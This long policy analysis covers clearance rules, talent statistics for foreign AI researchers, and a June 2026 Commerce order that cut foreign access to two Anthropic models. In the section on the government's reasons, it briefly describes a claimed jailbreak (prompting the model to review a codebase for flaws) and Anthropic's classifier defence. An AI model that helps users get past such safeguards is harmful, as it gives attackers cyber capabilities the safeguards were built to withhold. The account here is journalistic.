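The company must also have a clearance before it or its employees may see classified information, under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. An agency or an already cleared company has to sponsor it for one. Some senior managers must hold clearances for the company to have its own, so a foreign executive could be a problem even if no foreign researcher did classified work.

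Officials then ask whether a foreign interest could influence the company in a way that exposes secrets or disrupts a classified contract. They consider the investor's country, its record of espionage against the United States and any link to a foreign government. The remedies depend on how much power the investor has:

- If the investor has no right to a board seat, a board resolution shutting it out of classified information may be enough.
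- If it can have a seat but does not control the company, a security control agreement puts at least one cleared US citizen on the board as an outside director.
- If it controls the company, a special security agreement keeps its directors in a minority. Access to the most sensitive information may then need a separate finding that this serves the national interest.
- Alternatively, a controlling investor can hand its votes to cleared US citizens through a voting trust or proxy agreement, which leaves the company free to compete for any classified work.

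An American lab with a few foreign funds among its shareholders could probably address its foreign ownership with a resolution or a control agreement. Getting secure buildings accredited may take longer. Contractors told the NISPPAC meeting that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months, which is longer than the average Top Secret clearance. If a state project needed new secure offices or data centres, its researchers might get their clearances before they had anywhere to work.

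### Energy Department laboratories

The Department of Energy's national laboratories are a plausible home for a state AI project, since they already have supercomputers, guards and cleared staff. The department has its own clearances, L (roughly equivalent to Secret) and Q (roughly equivalent to Top Secret). These rest partly on the Atomic Energy Act, but applicants face the same guidelines on foreign ties as other clearance applicants, because the Department of Energy (2017) wrote SEAD 4 into its regulations. The department's contractors received 2,741 initial decisions at the Top Secret tier in the last three months of 2025, according to the NISPPAC slides, so clearing the staff of even one large lab would noticeably increase the caseload.

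The laboratories also employ many people who could never get a clearance. In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote to the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, urging him to curb Chinese nationals' access. The news agency IANS reported the department's figures for fiscal year 2025, as the senators cited them, in IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026):

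- about 1,900 short-term visits by Chinese nationals
- about 1,300 long-term research assignments
- about 2,100 formal employment positions
- more than 5,000 occasions on which Chinese nationals used laboratory facilities, in person or remotely

The senators called this "a systemic exposure of our National Labs" and asked how the department accounts for China's National Intelligence Law, which they said obliges Chinese citizens to help the country's intelligence services. That is a serious concern even for unclassified work, because unpublished results and contacts with cleared colleagues have intelligence value. But the figures measure access rather than harm. They mostly count events, so one scientist could appear many times, and the totals do not separate the weapons laboratories from those that do open science. They also do not show whether Chinese nationals could reach export-controlled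 technology, which the senators asked about.

The government laboratories already keep non-citizens on open research while cleared citizens work on secrets elsewhere in the same system. A state AI project could do the same if enough of its research stayed unclassified. The arrangement may not last, at least for Chinese nationals. Cotton, Lee and nine other senators had already pressed the department in January 2026. In March 2025 they had introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which would restrict access to the laboratories by nationals of adversarial countries. The June letter still described the Act as a proposal, so it had evidently not become law by then. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

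### Memorandum 11 and help with vetting

Labs have their own reasons to check staff who will never handle classified information. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships that could help labs with vetting and may also involve threat intelligence, joint security exercises and better protection for data centres. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the partnerships as voluntary.

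The memorandum does not mention the nationality of lab staff or define vetting assistance. Officials might search intelligence files for an employee's name, advise a lab on its questionnaire or warn it about recruitment methods. Just Security suggests that labs adapt the SEAD 4 guidelines for their most sensitive jobs and add continuous monitoring. A lab could then judge a Chinese researcher on her contacts, finances and conduct, and let her keep working on unclassified models if the results were reassuring. Passing would not give her a clearance, so it would no longer help her if the government later classified the work.

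The deadline for the partnerships was October 3, 2026. The memorandum does not require agencies to publish the terms, so outsiders may not learn which labs accepted help or what the checks involve.

The memorandum also directed officials to start building an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government to help with security problems as needed. The memorandum sets no citizenship requirement for joining, but under existing rules a foreign member could see classified material only with a Limited Access Authorization or a special exception.

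## Counts of who does frontier AI research and where researchers move

Labs don't publish their researchers' citizenship or immigration status, so outsiders estimating how many people a rule would bar have to start from counts of people who write AI papers.

### The 70 percent figure

The figure of roughly 70 percent foreign-born or foreign-educated comes from *Voices of Innovation*, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in 2023. CSET took the AI papers that people at US institutions published between 2010 and 2021, and listed the 100 researchers with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations and the 100 with the highest h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 30 if 30 of their papers have at least 30 citations each.) Some people were on more than one list, so the total was 217 researchers.

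CSET then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for evidence that each person was born, went to high school or took a degree abroad. It found such evidence for at least 152 of the 217, including 50 from China and 14 from India. It left out ambiguous cases, so it may have missed some immigrants.

These 217 people are quite unlike the staff of a frontier lab. About 74 percent held university posts while they were publishing, and by September 2022 most were late in their careers or retired. CSET thinks most of the immigrants among them arrived before 2010, so they have had plenty of time to become citizens, but it makes no claims about anyone's legal status. A rule against foreign persons might bar very few of the 152.

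### Conference authors

A second series of counts covers a broader and presumably younger group, researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The think tank MacroPolo sampled the 2019 and 2022 conferences. For 2022 it picked 186 papers at random and looked up all 867 authors, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. MacroPolo recorded where each author took a first degree, went to graduate school and worked. A researcher's "origin" in these counts is the country of the first degree.

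MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series at the Carnegie Endowment with *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), using AI tools to classify more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The 2019 results below are as reported in Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). Most of the 2022 results come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and the two Carnegie publications.

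| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | More than 10,000 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% or 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% or 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China, among those working in the United States | 27% | 38% | About 42% |

The two Carnegie publications give slightly different shares for where authors worked in 2022. The last figure in the table is the 38 percent for 2022 plus the four-point rise that Ma and Yang report.

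More of these authors now work in China than in the United States, but the conference has also roughly doubled in size. If the 2022 sample was typical, about 12,400 people wrote the papers accepted that year, and fewer than 6,000 of them worked in the United States. By 2025 that number had risen by about half, to nearly 9,000, even though the US share had fallen.

The earlier samples were small. MacroPolo puts its margin of error at 7 percentage points for the whole conference and somewhat more for subgroups. VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* reported that researchers with Chinese first degrees outnumbered those with American ones at US institutions in 2022, but the shares were 38 and 37 percent, a difference well within that margin. The 2025 sample is large enough that sampling error hardly matters, though the AI tools may have misclassified some people. According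 to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, The Economist did its own count for the same conference and found that half of the presenting researchers began their careers in China. That is a bit below Carnegie's 57 percent, but the two counts measure slightly different things.

The country of a first degree is also a poor guide to nationality. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. Wang grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but took his first degree at Berkeley, so a count based on first degrees would treat him as American. The opposite mistake must be common too, because someone with a first degree from Beijing may have been a US citizen for years. MacroPolo wrote that 42 percent of top researchers in 2022 were "foreign nationals" working in a different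 country, although it had checked their degrees, not their citizenship.

### A misquoted figure

Some widely repeated tracker figures are wrong. According to Just Security, MacroPolo found that the share of researchers with Chinese first degrees at "NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences" had risen from 29 to 38 percent in five years, and that US institutions now employ 72 percent of the AI researchers who studied in China.

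The 29 and 38 percent figures also appear in MacroPolo Archive's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, on a website that uses the think tank's name but describes itself as an independent research platform. They don't match the original series. In that series, the Chinese share of researchers working at US institutions was 27 percent in 2019 and 38 percent in 2022. The 29 percent figure is the Chinese share of all authors in 2019, so the supposed rise from 29 to 38 percent compares two different populations.

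The 72 percent is harder to trace, but it is inconsistent with Carnegie's finding that 69 percent of Chinese-origin authors worked in China in 2025. The site also reports that 59 percent of elite researchers work at US institutions and that only 11 percent of China-educated ones stay in China. Those figures match MacroPolo's 2019 shares for all authors working in the two countries, so someone appears to have relabelled old data. A reader who believed the site would wrongly think that most of China's best AI researchers were in the United States, where a US rule could apply to them.

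### From conference authors to lab staff

Even the correct figures don't give the share of foreign persons at a lab. Conference authors include professors and graduate students, and frontier labs keep much of their best work secret, so many of their researchers may publish little. With a few assumptions, you can still make a rough estimate for a hypothetical US lab with 1,000 researchers.

1. Suppose they resemble the NeurIPS 2022 authors at US institutions, 37 percent of whom had American first degrees. Then 630 of the 1,000 have foreign first degrees. Treat all 630 as immigrants and the other 370 as Americans by birth.
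2. Suppose half of the 630 have been in the country long enough to get a green card.
3. About 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top American AI PhD programmes have said they plan to apply for permanent residency or citizenship when eligible, according to CSET. Suppose the same share of the long-stayers applied and succeeded.

On these assumptions 233 of the 630 are now US persons, and 397 are still foreign persons. The second assumption is a pure guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

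| Share of the 630 who have been in the country long enough | Now US persons | Still foreign persons |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 117 | 513 |
| 50% | 233 | 397 |
| 75% | 350 | 280 |
| 100% | 466 | 164 |

So the same published figure is consistent with an export rule that bars a sixth of the researchers or half of them. The hypothetical lab in the earlier sections has 200 foreign persons among its 1,000 researchers. That may be an underestimate, because more than 90 percent of the 630 would have to be long-stayers to give a number that low here. But the estimate from this conversion could easily be too high, since the NeurIPS sample includes foreign graduate students on student visas who don't work at any lab.

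None of these counts separates green-card holders from naturalised Americans, so we can't estimate even roughly how many researchers would be excluded by a government takeover that required clearances.

The third assumption doesn't account for how much green-card waits vary by the applicant's country of origin. CSET reported in 2023 that in a common category for people with advanced degrees, Chinese AI professionals had to wait about four years, while Indians whose applications came up for review in November 2022 had already waited at least 11. The Cato Institute projected a 54-year wait for Indians who joined the queue in 2018. Leading researchers may qualify for faster categories. Still, an order covering every foreign person might bar a larger share of a lab's Indian researchers than of its Chinese ones, even though the security concern is mostly about China.

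### What the labs disclose

Anthropic came closest to discussing the subject in public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026, ahead of a planned share offering. It warned investors that changes to immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep highly qualified staff. Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the company also warned that its public positions on AI regulation could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel".

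The second warning is unusual because it describes a government using visas to punish a company, whereas ordinary restrictions aim to protect technology. Anthropic had reason to worry because it had been in open conflict with the administration for much of the year. But companies have a strong legal incentive to list every risk they can think of. The filing includes neither a count of affected staff nor an example of a completed visa action, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026).

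Rahman adds a number from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that handles visa petitions. It approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. It is tempting to divide this by the company's roughly 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, a figure from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The result is about 4 percent, but it isn't the share of foreign persons at Anthropic, for several reasons:

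- The 219 approvals built up over six years. Some of those people may have left the company, and others may have green cards by now.
- H-1B approvals can cover extensions as well as new hires, so the total may include some people more than once.
- The H-1B is only one route. Outstanding scientists can use the O-1 visa, and recent graduates can work for a time on their student visas. Staff in offices abroad need no US visa at all, though an export order can still cover them.
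- The approvals are for the whole company, and researchers are only part of it.

The last point alone makes a big difference to the estimate. Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 researchers. If the 219 were all current staff and spread evenly across the company, about 4 percent of the researchers would be on H-1Bs. If all 219 were researchers, the share would be 22 percent, not counting anyone on another visa.

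OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have not published a breakdown of their research staff by immigration status. USCIS keeps H-1B records by employer, but the totals for Google or Meta would combine a small number of frontier researchers with a much larger number of other engineers.

Axios' *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms* (2025) reported an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 US companies on a Forbes list of top AI start-ups. One was Elon Musk, who was born in South Africa and co-founded OpenAI. He is a US citizen, so neither an export rule nor a citizenship rule would bar him. zhangxinyue (2025) counted five people of Chinese descent among xAI's 12 founding members. Descent is an even weaker guide to legal status than birthplace, because it can include people whose families have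 been American for generations.

### Visa fees and green-card delays

In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee on certain H-1B petitions, saying it would stop abuse of the programme, keep employers from undercutting American wages and protect national security. One federal judge upheld the fee, but another, in Massachusetts, struck it down in June 2026. The administration appealed, and court orders were still blocking collection in late October, according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

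The administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 on some H-1B petitions, which would be added to the first fee if both survived. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked USCIS in September 2026 to withdraw the proposal.

A frontier lab could afford these fees. If both fees had applied to all 219 of Anthropic's approvals, the company would have paid about $45 million over six years. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Small start-ups, where some future lab researchers get their first jobs, would find it much harder to pay $200,000 per hire.

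Two other measures that Rahman describes seem more important for staffing. The administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a certification programme that is a key step towards many employment-based green cards. Researchers at those companies may therefore remain foreign persons for longer, and an export order would cover them during that extra time. The administration has also proposed ending the 60-day grace period in which foreign workers who lose a job can stay in the country and look for another employer. Without it, a visa holder whom a lab dismissed because of an access ban could quickly have to leave the United States.

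### The 30-to-1 ratio

In October 2026 the New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one researcher in China had moved in the opposite direction. The Straits Times also ran the article, under the title *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The ratio very probably comes from the Carnegie Endowment, which had published the same one two weeks earlier.

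Carnegie's ratio compares NeurIPS authors who have Chinese first degrees and work in the United States with those who have American first degrees and work in China. The shares in the table above imply that Carnegie's sample had roughly 1,400 people in the first group and about 50 in the second. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1.

Carnegie's balance of "talent flows" counts where people were in 2025, whenever they moved, so someone who came from Beijing in 2009 counts as much as someone who came last year. Carnegie's net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" also includes moves from earlier years. It roughly equals the 34 percent of authors who work in the country minus the 13 percent who have American first degrees, in a sample of just over 10,000.

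The ratio is also almost useless for telling whether Chinese researchers are going home. A returning researcher leaves the first group but doesn't join the second, because their first degree is Chinese. If half of the 1,400 went back to China, the ratio would still be about 15 to 1, which looks like a one-way flow towards the United States.

### Who stayed and who stopped coming

Finding out who goes home requires following the same people over time, which Sheehan and Zhuang did with the 2019 sample. It included 100 people with Chinese first degrees who were at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising", according to KrASIA, because relations between the two countries had been getting worse for years.

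With only 100 people, the true rate for the whole group could be from about 79 to 92 percent. Similarly, 87 percent of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers in CSET's older sample still had a US affiliation in September 2022. Most established researchers therefore seem to stay in the United States under ordinary conditions. But nobody had barred these people from their own work, so their choices are weak evidence about what excluded researchers would do. Only 41 of the 87 people worked for US companies, and 40 were professors, whom a rule aimed at frontier labs might not affect.

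The ten who went to China matter more than their number suggests, because two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. He learned in the United States and then built a leading competitor, which supporters of restrictions can reasonably cite. Restricting access to a lab's models would not have prevented that, however, because he studied at a university, where much of the research is public.

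The bigger change is among researchers who never come to the United States. In 2019, 37 percent of the authors with Chinese first degrees were at Chinese institutions. Carnegie puts the share working in China at 57 percent for 2022 and 69 percent for 2025. Ma and Yang give two likely reasons: China's AI industry now has more good jobs, and tighter visa rules make it harder for Chinese graduate students to get into the United States. The data can't separate their effects. A July 2026 study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford similarly found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad. As Hsiao (2026) reports in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, the study argues that the United States can't close the gap with visa curbs or export controls alone.

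American graduates could not easily fill the gap if arrivals kept falling. Older CSET research found that two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes at US universities were international and the number of domestic students had not grown since 1990. That may have changed during the AI boom, but a PhD takes years, so the people who could replace a lab's foreign researchers next year are mostly in the field already. Many later hires also start as foreign students. About 70 percent of the immigrants whom AI companies sponsored for green cards had studied at US universities.

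### China's recruitment and exit controls

China has been trying to attract researchers as well as keep its own. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, according to The Straits Times. Its recruitment programmes include one called Qiming, and Just Security notes that China has also tried to recruit top researchers with no ties to the country. Xi Jinping has set a national goal of "competitive advantages in talent competition" by 2035. Few foreigners have come so far, and the roughly 50 American-educated authors working in China may include some Chinese citizens who took a first degree in the United States and went home.

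China also makes it harder for some AI staff to leave. In the first half of 2026 the authorities began restricting foreign travel by private-company employees, including those at Alibaba and DeepSeek. Earlier limits mostly applied to officials, staff of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields. In September the authorities extended the controls to families, according to a Bloomberg report described by Antipov (2026) in *Китай удерживает ИИ-таланты дома. Ограничения на выезд распространили на семьи*. The spouses and children of some specialists now need official approval even for a short trip abroad.

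The partial travel controls cover founders of well-known start-ups, heads of strategically important technology companies and employees whose work bears on national security. The authorities have not published the criteria or said which jobs are listed. New State Council rules on entry and exit took effect on September 15 and allow restrictions in cases involving industrial or technological security, but the published text has no separate category for the families of AI specialists. It isn't clear how many people are affected. Several families had received notices by the end of September, and officials planned to add more names gradually.

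The exit controls probably reduce the number of experienced Chinese researchers who could move to a US lab, regardless of American visa policy. They may also discourage some Chinese researchers in California from going home, since a good job at a Chinese lab could mean asking permission for every family holiday abroad. The controls make it harder for a US lab to rehire Chinese researchers it loses to an access ban. If a ban pushed a researcher into a job at DeepSeek and Washington then lifted the ban, the researcher might not be allowed to leave China to return to the US lab.

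## The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by nationality, and the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. The restriction applied to its own employees as well as its customers. Anthropic has not published how many employees lost access, so the episode doesn't help much with counting foreign researchers, but it provides some evidence of what happens at a lab when such a rule arrives without warning.

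### Eighteen days

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. The company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

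Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

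| Period | Anthropic's foreign staff in the US | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Both models | Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| June 12–26 | Neither model without a licence | Neither model |
| June 26–30 | Mythos 5 only | Mythos 5 for approved US institutions |
| From June 30 | Both models | Fable 5 for the public from July 1, Mythos 5 for approved US institutions |

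Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that the second letter (third row) let "Anthropic's foreign national employees" use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. For four days, a British engineer in San Francisco could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5. This odd result was probably a by-product of negotiating one release at a time.

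The shutdown also shows how hard it is to screen customers by nationality. Chatbot customers typically give an email address and a payment card, and neither reveals whether a person in Chicago has a green card. Staff are much easier to screen, because a US employer already checks everyone's right to work and has to consider the export rules when it petitions for common work visas. Anthropic could probably have identified its foreign staff within a day or so, though doing it in 90 minutes on a Friday evening would have been difficult.

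### Green-card holders and staff abroad

Press accounts differed on which employees the order covered. Fortune (2026) wrote that it included Anthropic's "own non-citizen employees", which would cover green-card holders. Anthropic referred to "foreign national" employees, which ordinarily means the same thing.

The order did not bar green-card holders, refugees or people with asylum. Lutnick's letter required a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The EAR's definition of "foreign person" excludes those three groups, and Harvard Law Review reads the letter as using that definition.

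Rumours spread that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, could no longer use its models. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* repeated the rumour, but the article itself reported that he had a green card and was exempt. Anthropic would not confirm details about individual staff.

The second letter's phrase "foreign national employees" doesn't change this, because BIS uses "foreign national" and "foreign person" as synonyms. If Lutnick had meant all non-citizens, he would have been restoring access to green-card holders who had never lost it.

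The order would have barred two of the four imaginary researchers from the opening section, the British citizen and the Canadian born in China, but not the Chinese citizen with a green card or the naturalised American. That is a strange outcome for a measure meant to keep the models away from China. The order treated all foreign persons alike, whereas under the ordinary deemed-export rules the researcher's country matters a great deal, and a British engineer can often get controlled code without a licence.

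The letter restricted destinations as well as people. On its face, it would have required Anthropic to get a licence to send either model to an American employee in its London office, because that is an export to Britain whoever receives it. According to the German broadcaster DW, The New York Times called the order "unusually expansive" and noted that it could stop Anthropic's employees in allied countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom from using the models.

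The order named only two finished models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that access to all its others would continue. A foreign researcher could presumably keep training the next model, as long as the work didn't involve those two. That may have been hard in practice, because researchers constantly compare a new model with the last one and often use the strongest available model to write their code.

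### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details.

An official told Axios that another company had claimed to jailbreak Mythos, meaning that it had found a way round the model's safeguards (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, possibly within a few weeks.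 David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the technique as essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company later found in its own comparison that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, also spotted these flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

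The company ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back on sale. Still, the result for Kimi K2.7 is awkward for the government. Kimi is made in China, so if the result is right, Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable 5 for this. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's paper and told the Wall Street Journal that "it's not a jailbreak".

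The better argument for the order is that a more serious jailbreak might have followed. Anthropic accepts that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities at once. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. On that view, better safeguards justified taking the model offline for a few weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

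Hoefer mentions a second possible motive for the order, a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. Semafor had also reported that the administration thought some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China, apparently a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company.

These concerns are all about outsiders, and they don't explain why a British safety researcher at Anthropic's headquarters should lose access to a model she may have helped build. The published terms for lifting the order don't mention staff either. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, joint research and work on a common industry standard. The Pentagon had raised Anthropic's foreign workforce as a security concern in a court filing that March,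 but the June order probably covered foreign staff because a ban on exports to every foreign person automatically includes them.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

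Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the regulation is about particular countries, while the order covered every foreign person in the world. A rule on Chinese and Russian military intelligence seems unlikely to justify requiring a licence for a Canadian in California. Section 4817 seems a better fit, since it doesn't depend on that list of countries.

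The main objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use remotely, BIS said that nothing is exported unless technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June. Harvard Law Review adds that in 2016 BIS said "potential access" to technology is not in itself a release, because it reveals nothing.

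The government could answer that customers can copy a model's abilities from its replies. In "distillation", a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign labs such as DeepSeek of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. That is a fair point about the regulation's wording, but it is weaker as a practical comparison, because the essay calls reverse engineering difficult and inefficient, whereas distillation already seems to work well enough for Anthropic to complain about it.

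Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown infers that BIS did not already have that authority, since Congress would otherwise not need the bill. The inference is somewhat persuasive, but legislators sometimes pass a bill just to settle doubt about existing law, and this one was still pending in June 2026, having passed only the House of Representatives, in January.

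It is also unclear exactly what Commerce was controlling. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but Lutnick's letter covered the models. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

Most of these arguments help customers much more than researchers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export-control law because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review also accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release. So even if a court had ruled that prompting a model is not an export, Commerce could probably still have barred foreign persons from accessing the weights. A foreign employee who only sends prompts to a model would be in roughly the same position as a customer, unlike one who studies the model's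 internal activity.

No court ruled on these questions. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. Its product relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Commerce could therefore send another lab the same kind of letter, and the lab's lawyers would face the same unanswered questions.

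### Inside Anthropic

NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused* summarises employee messages from the following days that The New York Times saw. Managers changed their explanation several times. They first told some workers that foreign companies could have access to the models, while others later heard about a serious security flaw. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Another asked, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?"

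The quoted messages are about customers, the company's survival and its planned share offering. No one in them describes what it was like to lose access because of their nationality. We can't infer how foreign staff felt from a few messages chosen by a newspaper, and people worried about their visas may be reluctant to use a company system to write about losing access.

It's also unclear how much work the order prevented. In its two public posts, Anthropic described the shutdown for customers but did not explain what employees could still do with the models. The order kept Anthropic's foreign staff off both models for about ten working days. As a rough upper limit, if all 200 foreign persons among the hypothetical lab's 1,000 researchers had been idle for that time, the lab would have lost 2,000 working days, or about eight years of one person's work. The real loss would have been much smaller,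 because these researchers could have used other models and carried on with other projects.

A longer order would have been much worse. Under the letter, Anthropic was to apply for individual licences through BIS's ordinary online system. If the usual procedure for deemed exports applied, the hypothetical lab would have had to submit 200 applications and might have waited three months or more. Commerce instead restored Anthropic's foreign staff's access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, with a single clause in a letter. But Anthropic had the Commerce Secretary's personal attention, and a smaller lab might have had to wait in the queue.

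Rozenshtein warned three days after the order that it might bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The concern was reasonable, because Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards a month before the launch by moving staff from other teams, and some of them were presumably foreign. But the company produced its new classifier before the order ended. Perhaps its American and green-card staff were enough, or perhaps foreign colleagues could help without access to the model. The fix may also have been easy, since it only had to block one narrow technique.

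Eighteen days is far too short to measure how many people would leave. A researcher who wants to quit usually looks for another job first, and one on a work visa also needs the new employer to file a petition. The barred staff knew that their managers were negotiating and that the order might soon end. Many employees presumably had a large financial reason to wait, because Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share offering and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. Even if nobody resigned in June, we could infer little from that about the effect of a permanent ban.

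Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees at the end of September, but that company-wide total doesn't show whether foreign researchers were leaving or turning down offers, since it could rise even if they were. To measure departures, someone would need to follow Anthropic's foreign researchers over a year or two and compare them with its American researchers and with foreign researchers at other labs.

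The order may affect recruitment for longer than it affected access. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope" of the licence requirements if circumstances changed. A British researcher choosing between Anthropic and a lab in London now has to consider that she might lose access to her main tool at short notice. She might reasonably think the chance is small, but most applicants didn't have to think about it before June.

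### Concern at OpenAI and other companies

Other labs quickly saw that Commerce could do the same to them. The Information reported that the order had raised fears of a crackdown on foreign talent "at OpenAI and beyond". According to The State of AI's summary of the article, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff about it on Slack that weekend.

According to Just Security, The Information also reported the earlier proposal to bar foreign staff at every US lab, which the companies kept out of President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI. It is not clear which officials suggested it, whether they meant to include green-card holders, or how close it came to being adopted.

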